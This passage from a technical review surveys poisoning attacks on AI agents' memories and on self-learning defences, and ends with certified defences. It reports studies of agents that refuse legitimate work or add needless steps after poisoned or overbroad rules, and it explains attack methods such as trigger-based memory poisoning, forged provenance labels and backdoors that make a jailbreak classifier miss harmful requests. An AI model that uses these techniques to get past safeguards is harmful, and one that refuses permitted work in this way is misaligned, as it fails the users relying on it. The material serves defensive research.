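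This was a small test, with one pair of patients and a crude search that compares spelling. Sunil and colleagues expect that the millions of records in a real hospital would make the attack very difficult. That is plausible for attacks that rely on a poisoned record's ordinary similarity to the query, but less so for MemPoison, which uses a trigger chosen to make the poisoned record outrank legitimate ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a single poisoned record among as many as 7,000 legitimate ones still came first in over 95% of searches that contained the trigger. A full memory makes an agent safer from attacks that rely on ordinary similarity, but a defender cannot assume that an attacker will choose that kind.

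There is less evidence from commercial products. TechRadar reports demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the weakness extends beyond laboratory agents. But demonstrations by researchers do not show that criminals use the technique widely, and none of these experiments measured how many real users it has harmed.

### Recording where a memory came from

An obvious defence is to keep only memories that prove useful. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, explain why this fails: an attacker writes a poisoned entry to look useful, so a filter that judges usefulness keeps it. Their system, CURATOR, also considers provenance, which is the record of where an entry came from. It gives each entry a score:

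score = (value − λ × harm) / size in bytes

The value estimates how much the entry will help with future tasks. The harm consists of the risk that the entry is too specific to an unrelated past task and a provenance risk between 0 and 1. The provenance risk depends on whether the entry came from outside, from another agent or from the agent itself, how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it resembles an instruction.

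Suppose a poisoned entry has an estimated value of 0.8, a specificity risk of 0.1 and a provenance risk of 0.9. With λ at 1, value minus harm is −0.2, so the agent rejects it. Without the provenance risk, the result would be 0.7, which might rank the entry among the best in memory.

The researchers planted between two and fifteen poisoned entries in the memories of agents built on three small language models. Attacks succeeded nearly 80% of the time without the provenance term and never with it. Accuracy was about 60% either way, so the protection did not come from rejecting useful memories wholesale. In a physical test, two robot-arm controllers and a hub exchanged memories over a wireless link. Attacks that were passed from one machine to another succeeded 64% of the time without the provenance check and 3% with it.

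These results rest on several assumptions, the first of which is that the origin labels are correct. When attackers could forge a label to make an entry appear to come from the agent itself, they succeeded up to 30% of the time with fifteen entries. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the rule as a prior, not a proof of origin.

The label also has to stay accurate when the agent rewrites the content. When an assistant summarises an email, the claims in the summary still come from the sender. If the system labels the summary as the agent's own work, an attacker who sent the email gets a false label without having to forge one. MINJA exploits a similar gap by getting the agent itself to produce the poisoned record. A sound rule would be to label every summary with the least trusted source that contributed to it.

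A third assumption is that poisoned entries resemble instructions or reinforce themselves. CURATOR accepts honest entries from other agents, even though they come from outside, because they do neither. But a false statement of fact, such as a fake new email address for a colleague, may not resemble an instruction either. Wu and colleagues removed the whole provenance term in their comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the protection came from knowing an entry's origin and how much from spotting instruction-like wording.

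Finally, every entry must pass through the check. An attacker who can write to the database directly, as AgentPoison assumes, could avoid it.

Forcepoint's proposal, as TechRadar describes it, would address some of these gaps. The system stores each memory with its source, a risk score and whether the user confirmed it. If a new entry contradicts an old one, the system holds the new entry until the user decides. It also gives extra scrutiny to claims about payments, bank details or security contacts, whatever their source. The hold would catch the false email address if the agent already knew the real one and treated the two as contradictory, but the system would also have to ask the user about every genuine change.

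### Filtering and repairing a memory

Some defences examine the text of an entry instead of its origin. Wang and colleagues tried discarding entries with high perplexity, meaning wording to which a language model assigns a low probability. The strictest filter they tested reduced MemPoison's success rate to 40%, but the agent then answered only 71% of ordinary questions correctly because the filter had also discarded legitimate memories. When they rephrased both the entries and the users' requests, the attack still succeeded 77 to 89% of the time, depending on which model did the rephrasing.

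Sunil and colleagues used a language model to help score how far each new entry could be trusted. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, so it stored no poison but also learned nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with a perfect trust score, and 54 of them were malicious. This test does measure threat recognition, since the system had to decide which entries were attacks. But they don't report how many of the 69 entries rejected with Gemini were legitimate, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

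Bhardwaj scores the agents that write to a shared memory, not the individual entries. An agent's trust rises when it behaves consistently and falls when it contradicts established facts, and below 0.3 it can no longer write. In simulations, honest agents ended with trust of about 0.95 and a constant poisoner with 0.05. A "sleeper" that behaved well for 100 operations and then poisoned for 100 fell from 0.90 to 0.25. If each bad operation counted equally, the trust it had built up would have let it poison the memory about 77 times before it crossed the 0.3 limit.

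One way to find poison already in memory is to repeat a task, leaving out a different retrieved memory each time, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *DriftGuard* (2026), which tries to detect harmful memories while an agent is in use, notes that this requires one full repetition per retrieved memory, or ten for an agent that consults ten memories.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a cheaper repair called DREAM. It adds small random disturbances to the numbers that represent each memory and scores how stable the memory remains. Those that score well below average become suspects. DREAM then reduces a suspect's weight w in future searches step by step instead of deleting it:

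new w = w × e^(−d)

The decay rate d is higher for memories that repeatedly look suspicious and lower for those that have proved useful. At a constant rate of 0.5, a memory keeps about 8% of its weight after five rounds. The researchers report that DREAM cut the success of backdoor attacks such as AgentPoison by over 95%.

The method assumes that only a small fraction of memories are malicious. If many were poisoned, the average would shift towards them and they would stand out less. The allowance for useful memories may also be a weakness, since an attacker could write an entry that helps with ordinary tasks and causes harm only when a trigger appears.

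### Recognising an attack before and after storage

An experiment by Wang and colleagues bears on whether an agent still treats an attack as a threat once it is in memory. They tested MemPoison on Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent, by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. Hermes uses the same language model to decide what to save and to answer questions later. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models tested, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6.

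In an earlier test, where a separate memory system saved the memories and Opus only wrote answers from them, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training helps a model more when it decides what to store than when it reads what is already stored. The two tests used different agents, so the difference may have other causes. But if the explanation is right, the model can recognise a malicious claim from a stranger and still accept the same claim from memory.

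The Hermes test did not count how many legitimate preferences each model refused to save, so it measures only half of threat recognition. It also covers only one kind of harmful advice. An agent's wider judgement is at greater risk when its memory holds its security rules. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this case.

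## Can a defence that learns from attacks learn the wrong lesson?

Some AI agents have a defence that writes new security rules from the attacks it observes. An attacker who succeeds once can therefore influence the next rule. In experiments, the resulting rule still stopped the attack but was so broad that the agent also refused legitimate work.

### From a successful attack to a written rule

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes SED, a defence that adds rules to a library and leaves the agent's model frozen. After each task, a separate call to the same model acts as a judge. It reads the whole record of the task, including anything the agent's tools returned, and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the judge describes what went wrong, and a language model turns the description into at most three rules. Each rule states when it applies, what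 signs to look for and how to respond. SED merges duplicate rules and groups specific rules under more general ones.

When the next request arrives, SED finds up to three rules close to it in meaning and adds them to the agent's instructions, along with the general rules above them. SED saves nothing from tasks the judge labels harmless, so every rule comes from a real or supposed failure.

The researchers tested SED on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as paying bills while some of the content they read contains hidden instructions. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 49% of the time against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. SED reduced this to 0.42%, compared with 3.7% for the best rival defence, and the agent still completed about 90% of ordinary tasks.

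They also used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with an automated attacker called X-Teaming that rewrites each request in response to the agent's answers. X-Teaming succeeded with 7.8% of the requests against SED and 35.2% against the best rival. SED's lead was much smaller on two models that were harder to attack in the first place: 8.5% against 10.1% on GLM-5.2, and 10.5% against 13.9% on Kimi K3.

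In a separate run with GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues stopped SED from learning after the first 100 harmful requests. X-Teaming succeeded with 13.4% of requests over the whole run, compared with 9.4% when SED kept learning and 23.4% with no defence, so continuing to learn from attacks made this agent better at resisting them.

### One attack and an overbroad rule

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang tested what else SED learns from an attack. They report that SED's released code for AgentDojo used the benchmark's answer key to decide what to save. A company would not have this key in practice, so they first changed the code to have SED's judge decide instead.

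In one attack, an attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent reads while working in Slack, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. If the agent obeys, the judge correctly labels the episode harmful. The right lesson is that an agent should not change a channel's membership because a document tells it to. But SED can write a rule that treats all membership changes as unsafe, and the agent then refuses when its own user asks for one.

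The main experiment had ten runs with the model Nemotron. In each run, SED learned from one successful membership attack. The researchers then froze its rules and gave the agent five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people, and four unrelated ones. For comparison, they ran SED with rules from normal operation, which included one ordinary injection but not the membership attack.

Without the membership attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks. After the attack, it completed 18 of 50, and every run included at least one refusal. The agent still completed all the unrelated tasks. The original attack succeeded in none of 60 trials, although it had worked in all six places where the researchers tried it on an agent without rules.

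SED therefore kept treating the attack as a threat but exceeded the limit on false alarms, the other half of the retention requirement. An operator could easily overlook the false alarms. If membership requests make up 1% of an agent's work and 64% of them now fail, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.64 percentage points.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The agent completed 36% of the membership tasks in the first set of runs (95% confidence interval 24–50%) and 52% in a second set of ten runs (38–65%). The intervals overlap, and Noor and Jiang attribute the difference to variation in the service that ran the models. Every poisoned run in both sets scored below the unpoisoned result.

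One poisoned episode was enough, and more of them did not broaden the rule. Later harmless work weakened the effect, and the success rate recovered to about 60–65%. But SED never deleted the rule, and the agent still had trouble with requests to add several people at once.

### Agents that resisted the first step

This kind of poisoning starts only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Nemotron did so in 15 of 16 trials across a Slack and a banking setting, and gpt-oss-120b in 13 of 16. SED also became too restrictive with gpt-oss-120b, but less consistently, because some of its rules were suitably narrow. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each obeyed 0 of 16 instructions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash obeyed 0 of 16 in the banking setting. In those trials, SED had no harmful episode to learn from.

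The agents that most need a defence like SED are therefore also the most exposed to this attack. But an agent that resists these instructions may still follow others, and a single successful one could be enough to produce an overbroad rule.

### Five attempts to make SED miss attacks

Noor and Jiang also tried to weaken SED's protection directly, in five ways:

- They wrote an attack whose instructions were meant to end up inside the new rule. The rule-writing model described the attack in general terms and left the instructions out.
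- They filled the library with other entries to crowd out a useful rule. SED selects rules by relevance, so the useful one stayed near the top.
- They added related rules, hoping that SED would combine them into an unsafe general one. SED kept the protection or strengthened it.
- They planted false evidence of harm, such as fake audit logs and receipts, in the results returned by tools. The judge looked at what the agent had done and was not fooled in any of ten cases.
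- They split a harmful outcome into steps that each looked harmless. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

SED's design probably explains much of this. Its rules tell the agent what to refuse or ignore, and successful attacks only add more of them, so one more rule is enough to make SED too strict. To make SED miss an attack it has learned to stop, an attacker has to displace the relevant rule or get SED to rewrite it in a weaker form, as the second and third attempts tried to do.

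The tests were small, though. The forged evidence failed in all ten attempts, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends to 28%. An attacker who kept revising the forgeries in response to the judge's decisions might also do better.

### Learning from false alarms

The same fault can appear without an attacker. In controlled tests with harmless tasks, SED's judge sometimes labelled legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone allowed to read it. SED can then write a rule against an action that was never an attack. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning, but they did not measure how often it happens.

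Le and colleagues had seen something similar on AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and harmless versions of tool-use tasks. They took 14 rules that SED had written from 11 harmful episodes and applied them to the harmless tasks. Refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the average score fell from 66.9 to 64.7. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score was lower still, at 63.1. Some of these tasks reached a legitimate goal through a step that looked harmful on its own, such as paying an investigator through a dark-web site. The judge labelled them harmful, and the new rules blocked similar legitimate tasks.

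Even a fairly accurate judge could produce many such rules, because most of an agent's work is harmless. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 tasks include a successful attack. A judge that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks will save about 110 episodes, and about 100 of them will contain no attack.

### Teaching the exception along with the rule

One remedy is to show the defence what it should continue to allow. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and one similar but harmless. Each entry in its memory lists conditions for blocking a request and conditions for permitting it. For example, an entry about requests for weapons instructions that use fiction as a pretext also permits questions about safety procedures. A separate guard model reads the relevant entries and decides whether a request may reach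 the agent.

Learning from pairs greatly reduced false refusals. On AgentHarm, the full system refused 6.3% of harmless requests on average and let through 25.9% of harmful ones. Without learning from pairs, it refused 26.2% of harmless requests and let through 28.3% of harmful ones.

Noor and Jiang applied the idea to SED by giving the rule-writing model a legitimate membership request alongside the attack. Someone has to choose a suitable request, so they also built an automatic check. When SED proposes a rule, a model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action. The rule is too broad if it would block these requests, or if it forbids an action such as adding a member regardless of where the instruction came from. SED then rewrites the rule, at most twice. If no version is narrow enough and still catches the original attack, SED keeps the narrowest one that catches it.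 This resembles the RONI defence for spam filters.

The table shows the share of legitimate membership tasks that each agent completed. For gpt-oss-120b, the share covers only the two tasks that the agent could do reliably before the poisoning.

| | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| SED without the membership attack | 100% | 100% |
| SED after the attack | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
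| With the automatic check | 88% | 60% |

The original attack still failed in all 60 trials under both repairs. Neither repair was clearly better overall, since the difference on Nemotron could be due to chance and the ranking was reversed on gpt-oss-120b. But with the automatic check, Nemotron managed to add several people at once in eight of ten runs, compared with three of ten with the matched example. A single example covers only one kind of legitimate request, while the check generates several.

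In the Nemotron runs with the check, 15 of the 25 proposed rules were already narrow enough, nine became narrow after rewriting, and one stayed too broad. Some of the remaining refusals happened even though the rule correctly allowed requests from the agent's own user. The agent refused these requests because they looked so much like the attack. Checking a rule's wording therefore isn't enough to show how an agent will apply it.

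### Poisoning a paired memory

Choi and colleagues used HarmBench to test two attackers against their own defence. One controlled the feedback the defence learns from, and the other could write entries directly into its memory. Each attacker tried two strategies: storing harmless requests as attacks to cause refusals, and storing attacks as harmless to let them through. The table compares the clean system with one poisoned at a 20% rate. The two strategies have different starting points because they were tested separately.

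| Strategy and access | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless stored as attacks, through feedback | not reported | 10.8% → 15.4% |
| Harmless stored as attacks, written directly | not reported | 10.8% → 32.1% |
| Attacks stored as harmless, through feedback | 2.1% → 2.5% | 5.0% → 9.2% |
| Attacks stored as harmless, written directly | 2.1% → 2.1% | 5.0% → 7.5% |

Even the poison designed to let attacks through mostly increased refusals. The percentages are consistent with tests of 240 requests. If so, the rise in attack success from 2.1% to 2.5% is one extra successful attack. Choi and colleagues explain that the guard treats entries as background information and makes its own decision, so a false entry alone cannot make it accept a request. The false entries that came through feedback also rarely reached the guard, because the search for relevant entries returned them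 only 2.3% to 7.5% of the time and a second check removed at least a third of those.

Cutting the search weight of unvetted entries to a tenth kept any of the directly written poison from reaching the guard, and false refusals returned to 10.8%, the same rate as in the clean system. Like CURATOR's provenance score, this fix depends on accurate labels.

Even without poisoning, the defence became stricter as it learned from attacks. The researchers sent it 12 streams of requests, each mixing harmless requests with a type of attack that was new to it. False refusals rose in 11 of them. In one stream of persuasive requests on AgentHarm, attack success fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. That may be a worthwhile trade, but it shows that learning the exceptions does not stop the defence from becoming more cautious.

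### Over-cautious lessons in ordinary agents

Agents that learn to do ordinary work can become too cautious in a similar way. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that review their past tasks and write general lessons for later. An attacker with an ordinary user account submits unusual cases, each with a solution that works in that case and a warning that ignoring the solution would lead to disaster. Each case looks reasonable, but the agent draws too general a lesson.

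In one example, the agent reviewed trips that ended badly because nobody had checked for a hurricane or a blizzard, and concluded that it must check the forecast before booking any travel. When a user later asked for a flight to an indoor business meeting, the agent made an unnecessary weather query first. In a medical example, the agent learned to prioritize the condition with the worst possible outcome. It then diagnosed dengue fever in a patient whose symptoms pointed to chikungunya, a related but usually less dangerous disease.

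With GPT-4o, the attack reduced accuracy on maths problems from 91% to 40%, and on medical questions from 87% to 43%. In tasks that required tools, the average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.9. Without the warnings, the attack's success rate on maths fell from 59% to 15%. The lessons also lasted in the tool tasks, where the attack still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 harmless queries.

Having several agents debate a lesson before saving it cut the attack's success rate on maths from 59% to 29%. Using a model to check for harmful or false content cut it only to 40%, because the individual cases contained little that was false.

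The attack worked best when every case the agent reviewed came from the attacker, and had little effect when most were ordinary. SED's rule-writing model is close to the first situation, because SED discards every task that the judge considers harmless. This may help explain why one membership attack was enough and why a matched legitimate example helped.

These agents were solving maths and medical problems, so the results are weak evidence about whether they would miss an attack. The results do show that caution can cause errors, and an agent that always expects the worst outcome will sometimes misjudge which danger it faces.

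### Retraining that hides attacks

Choi and colleagues' defence and SED both failed by becoming too cautious, but this is narrow evidence that defences that learn from attacks generally fail this way. Noor and Jiang studied one defence, with one model as its judge and rule-writer, and poisoned rules about one kind of permission. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the guard's instructions and wrote false exceptions to exploit them. Such an attacker would target the part of memory that tells the guard what to allow. SED, which stores prohibitions, has no such part.

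A third kind of defence failed in both directions. In a method called Rapid Response, a classifier screens prompts to catch jailbreaks, which are designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. When a new jailbreak gets through, another model writes variations of it, and the developer retrains the classifier on them. Huang, Chang and colleagues report in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that Anthropic uses this method in its safeguards.

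The attacker could influence some of the jailbreaks used for retraining, but not the harmless examples or the labels. Poisoning 1% of a training set of 6,000 took only 18 submitted jailbreaks. In one set of attacks, the classifier learned to flag 100% of harmless multiple-choice questions, or 98% of questions about professional law, while usually not flagging other subjects.

In another set, the classifier learned a backdoor, a failure that the five attacks on SED could not produce. When a trigger was present, it missed up to 96% of harmful requests and many jailbreaks of the types it had just trained on. With a different trigger, it missed 87% of harmful requests, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned classifier.

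The two defences probably fail differently because they change different things when they learn. SED adds a written prohibition, which cannot directly make another request look safe. Retraining adjusts a classifier's weights, so examples of attacks can also change which features it treats as signs of safety. If so, whether a defence becomes too strict or too lenient depends on its update rule, and an operator cannot assume that it will err on the side of caution.

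Huang and colleagues found that a model trained to resist prompt injection could write the variations more safely. Using this model cut false alarms on law questions from 98% to 0%. But their attacks used fixed text, and they expect an attacker who adapts to the defence to do better.

### How excess refusals could remove the protection

Causing refusals can itself be an attacker's goal, as in the focused attack on a rival's bid. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2024 study of language-model safeguards, describes an attack that uses false alarms to block legitimate users.

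Refusals could also lead to missed attacks later, as with spam filters. Huang and colleagues argue that too many false alarms may force a developer to loosen a classifier's threshold, which lets more jailbreaks through. An operator might even switch the defence off. This is an inference about what people would do, since none of these experiments included an operator who could make that choice.

If it happened, even short interruptions would be costly. Suppose an agent faces AgentDojo's attacks at a steady rate, and its operator switches SED off 10% of the time. The average attack success rate would be

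0.1 × 49% + 0.9 × 0.42% ≈ 5.3%

This is worse than the best rival defence, which had a rate of 3.7% when left on throughout. An attacker who caused the refusals could also wait for the interruption, when the rate would be 49%.

Deleting only the rule that blocks membership requests would be less drastic. But that rule contains what SED learned from the membership attack, so deleting it might let the same attack succeed again. The operator would need to replace it with a narrower rule. Some agents can also lose protection without anyone deciding to remove it. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that a guard that runs out of resources may let actions through if its designers set it to do so.

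A defence could instead treat lost usefulness as a fault that needs correcting. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HARD, which revises an agent's defences when an attack succeeds or when the agent fails at its legitimate task. It tries to make the smallest change that fixes the problem. In tests, attacks through poisoned memory succeeded 6.7% of the time, and agents kept between 91.9% and 95.0% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. The attackers in these tests wanted the agent to leak information or take unauthorised actions, so the results don't show whether someone could manipulate how HARD revises its defences. If a system like this relied on users to report excessive refusals, an attacker could send false reports to loosen a rule, as spammers tried to do with Gmail's filter.

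## Which guarantees can be proved against an attacker who adapts?

Researchers have proved upper bounds on the harm an attacker can do if they watch a model learn and choose each poisoned input in response. So far, these proofs cover either simple models or training runs of limited length. Many bound the average error, which can stay low even when a detector misses every attack.

A proved limit of this kind is called a certificate. It covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks the researchers tried. The tests of the ANTIDOTE traffic detector, for example, included no chaff designed against ANTIDOTE.

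### Certificates for a model trained once

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied classifiers that train once on a fixed data set. The attacker knows the algorithm and all n clean examples, and adds εn poisoned ones. The defender discards outliers, then chooses the model with the lowest total loss (a measure of error) on what remains. The certificate is roughly

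worst-case loss ≤ average loss on clean data + ε × largest loss on any example the outlier filter accepts

The defender can calculate the right-hand side for any model and use the lowest result. The limit holds because training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the combined data. If another model does well on the clean data and never very badly on anything the filter accepts, its total loss is low, and the trained model's total loss must be at least as low. The trained model's loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed that total. The argument also assumes that future data resemble the clean examples and that the outlier filter removes few important ones.

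For a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, the certificate guaranteed an error rate of at most 7% when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The strongest attack found caused 4% error. But the guarantee relied on an outlier filter that used the true centre of each class, which a real defender would have to estimate. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%.

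Text was harder to protect than images. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error on film reviews from 12% to 23%, even though the filter was given the true centres. The Enron spam data was also easier to attack, with a large gap between the certificate and the best attack. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute text's vulnerability to its many irrelevant words, which give an attacker more room to build examples that pass the filter.

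The proof does not carry over to online learning because an online learner never searches for the model that best fits all its data. It takes one small step after each input, so the result depends on the order of the inputs, and an attacker who sees the current model can exploit that. A filter that retrains from scratch every night is closer to the original setting. The certificate would apply each night, however the attacker chose the poison, if the total stayed within εn and the attacker could not influence the outlier filter. Calculating it would still require clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend their method for comparing designs, not for guaranteeing a system in use.

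### Limits on how long an attack lasts

A guarantee that assumes a limited number of poisoned examples is of little use if an attacker can keep opening accounts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) assumes a limit on the attacker's time instead. It also assumes that the system records when each example arrived and that nobody can backdate one. Its defence trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest models' predictions.

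Suppose 24 monthly models vote on a phishing message, and 20 of them flag it. An attack that lasts seven months can reach only seven models, even if the attacker sends millions of messages. In the worst case it changes seven votes, and the models still flag the message by 13 to 11.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting 191,939 news headlines into 41 categories. With 24 models, they could certify a sizeable share of the predictions against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6–9 months. Even without an attack, a model trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time, so many of the predictions were not worth certifying.

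The proof in this work still holds if the attacker watches every model and adapts, because it only counts how many models the poison could have reached, and adapting doesn't change that number. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that the work does not address adaptive attackers because the attacker poisons a stored data set all at once. The proof's real weakness is long attacks. Once an attack has lasted more than 12 months, even a unanimous vote of 24 models guarantees nothing, and spammers can easily keep going for years.

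The proof also assumes that the attack does not change the honest data. A filter that labels its own training mail breaks this assumption, because a model poisoned in March might mislabel honest messages in April, after the attacker has left. Voting may slow the response to new threats. If only models trained after a new kind of phishing appeared can recognise it, the filter will take 13 months to start flagging it.

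### Regret when someone corrupts the feedback

Other guarantees cover systems that learn by trial and error. Suppose a company has several spam filters, picks one for each message, and gets feedback only on the one it picked. Researchers call this a bandit problem and measure performance by regret, which is the reward the best single filter would have earned minus the reward the company earned.

A standard method tries each filter in turn and drops those that seem worse. An attacker who corrupts a few early rounds can get the best filter dropped permanently. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, solved this by running several copies of the method at different speeds. The slower copies learn from a small random sample of the rounds, so they receive little of the corrupted feedback, and they can override the faster ones. This assumes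 the attacker sees all past choices and the probability of each possible next choice, but cannot see the random choice in advance.

Let C be the total corruption, found by adding up the largest change the attacker makes to any reward in each round. With K filters and T rounds, the expected regret is at most a constant times

sum over the worse filters of (K × C + ln T) × ln(KT) / gap

The gap is the difference in average reward between that filter and the best one. The system does not need to know C in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that for any method that performs near its best without an attack, regret must grow in proportion to C, apart from logarithmic factors.

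This guarantee is useful against a limited amount of corruption but weak when the attacker corrupts a steady share of the rounds. If two filters differ by 0.1 units of reward per message, always using the worse one would lose 100,000 units over a million messages. When C is 100, the formula gives a bound of about 31,000, leaving out the unknown constant. If the attacker fully corrupts 1% of the rounds, C is 10,000 and the bound rises to 2.9 million, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the loss from always using the worse filter.

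*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved the method, and *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extended this kind of guarantee to systems that learn which items to recommend in a list. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* measures a similar total for models that learn a series of tasks. Its attacker knows the current model and tries to maximise the excess error on all tasks so far.

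Regret compares a system only with the choices available to it. If every filter the company can choose from misses a new kind of phishing, these messages add nothing to the company's regret, however many get through.

### An attacker who responds to every update

Bose and colleagues set out to certify online learners against a fully adaptive attacker. The model has parameters θ, such as the weights of a classifier, and updates them after each input z:

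θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), z(t))

F can be any update rule. The input comes from the attacker with probability ε and otherwise from honest users, whose data follow a fixed distribution. The attacker sees everything the model has done so far and can send any input from a permitted set A, such as all inputs below a certain size.

The attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, because the model's future depends on its past only through its current parameters. The parameters are the state, the poisoned input is the attacker's action, and the update moves the model to a new state, partly at random. The attacker tries to maximize average harm over an unlimited period. Finding the best strategy directly is usually impractical because there are infinitely many states.

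Theorem 1 gives a limit without finding that strategy. For any function λ that assigns a number to each state,

ρ ≤ the largest value, over all θ and a, of E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

The symbols mean:

- ρ is the long-run average harm under the attacker's strategy.
- θ is any set of parameters the model could have.
- a is any poisoned input in the permitted set A.
- θ′ is the set of parameters after the next update.
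- E is the average over everything random in that update, including whether the input comes from the attacker or an honest user.
- ℓ(θ) is the harm the model does while its parameters are θ, such as its error on some set of inputs.
- λ(θ) can be thought of as the harm "in store" when the parameters are θ.

The expression on the right adds the current harm to the expected change in future harm, λ. If this sum never exceeds some number B, the harm at one step can exceed B only when λ is expected to fall. Over many steps, the changes in λ cancel out except for the difference between its first and last values. As long as λ stays within fixed limits, that difference divided by the number of steps approaches zero, so the long-run average harm cannot exceed B.

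Bose and colleagues prove the theorem through weak duality. They describe the attacker's problem as choosing how often the model is in each state and which input to send there. One more update must leave these frequencies unchanged, and the function λ penalizes violations of this constraint. By weak duality, any choice of λ gives a value at least as high as the best the attacker can achieve, so the certificate remains valid even if a poor choice makes it loose.

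### A running average, worked through

The simplest example is a running average of single numbers. Suppose honest inputs have a mean of 0 and the estimate moves a fraction η of the way towards each new input:

θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz

If a share ε of the inputs sits at distance R from the true mean, the estimate settles on average εR away from that mean. With 5% of inputs at distance 10, it shifts by 0.5.

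Could an attacker who watches the estimate do better? Let the harm be the displacement itself, so ℓ(θ) = θ. Each update removes a fraction η of any existing displacement. A displacement of θ today therefore contributes θ + (1 − η)θ + (1 − η)²θ + …, or θ/η in total. This is the harm in store, so we set λ(θ) = θ/η. The expression in the theorem becomes

[(1 − η)θ/η + εa] + θ − θ/η = εa

Every term with θ cancels. The permitted input a can be at most R, so the certificate is εR, or 0.5 in the example. An attacker who sends the same extreme input every time reaches this bound, so watching the estimate gives an attacker no advantage. With λ = 0, the theorem would give only the largest possible displacement, which is 10 if no input lies farther out than 10.

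The centroid detector's limit, ν/(1 − ν), is slightly higher because the region it accepts moves with the centroid, whereas the permitted region here stays fixed.

Watching the estimate does help an attacker if harm is measured as the squared distance from the true mean, because the attacker can push in whichever direction chance has already moved the estimate. Bose and colleagues used this measure in a test with 20-dimensional data. Their defence added random noise to each update, and they tuned the shape of the noise on ten distributions. On 50 others, they report much smaller errors with the defence than without it. But an attacker could ignore the noise and displace the estimate as much as before, and the noise would add its own error. The improvement may therefore depend on the particular attack they tested.

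### Tests on images and reward models

Bose and colleagues also calculated certificates for linear classifiers, which weight each feature of an input and add up the results. They measured harm with the hinge loss:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − margin)

The margin is positive for a correct answer and larger when the classifier is more confident. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never lower than the error rate. A certified loss of 0.2, for instance, guarantees an error rate of at most 20%.

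The classifiers had to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, items of clothing, or objects in small photographs, and the attacker supplied 1% to 5% of the inputs. A network trained beforehand turned each picture into about 30 numbers, and only the linear classifier on top kept learning. The researchers tested learning rates and penalties on large weights on other pairs, such as 4 and 9, looking for settings that gave both a low loss on clean data and a low certificate. They then applied those settings to 1 and 7.

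Bose and colleagues then tried three attacks. Two used the current model to calculate a harmful input, in one large step or several small ones, and the third gave an ordinary example the wrong label. The losses from these attacks were consistently below the certificate. They plot this gap but do not report its size. The true worst case lies between the losses they measured and the certificate. None of the three attacks involves planning ahead, so a better attacker might do more damage. The certificate may also be too pessimistic, because they considered only quadratic functions for λ and simplified the calculation in ways that can raise the limit.

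The reward-model tests used HelpSteer, a public collection of chatbot answers that people have scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A linear model learned to predict these scores. Both the certificate and the damage from attacks were higher with poorly chosen settings, so even a loose certificate can help a developer choose settings. But these results give no guarantee to a developer who trains a whole neural network on user feedback.

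The certificates also require a sample of data that the attacker has not touched. Tuning on similar tasks may produce good settings for a new task, but it gives no guarantee on the new data. The theorem does not cover concept drift or an attacker who saves up poisoned inputs and sends them in a burst.

### Average error and missed attacks

ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* suggests fraud detection as one use for this research, in which the company was involved. Because fraud is rare, average error is a poor measure of success. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that misses every attack and raises no false alarms has an error rate of 0.1%.

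More generally, the miss rate can be as high as the overall error rate divided by the share of inputs that are attacks. A certificate for overall error therefore guarantees little about the miss rate when attacks are rare, as the table shows.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Highest possible miss rate if overall error is at most 1% | Highest possible miss rate if overall error is at most 0.1% |
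|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
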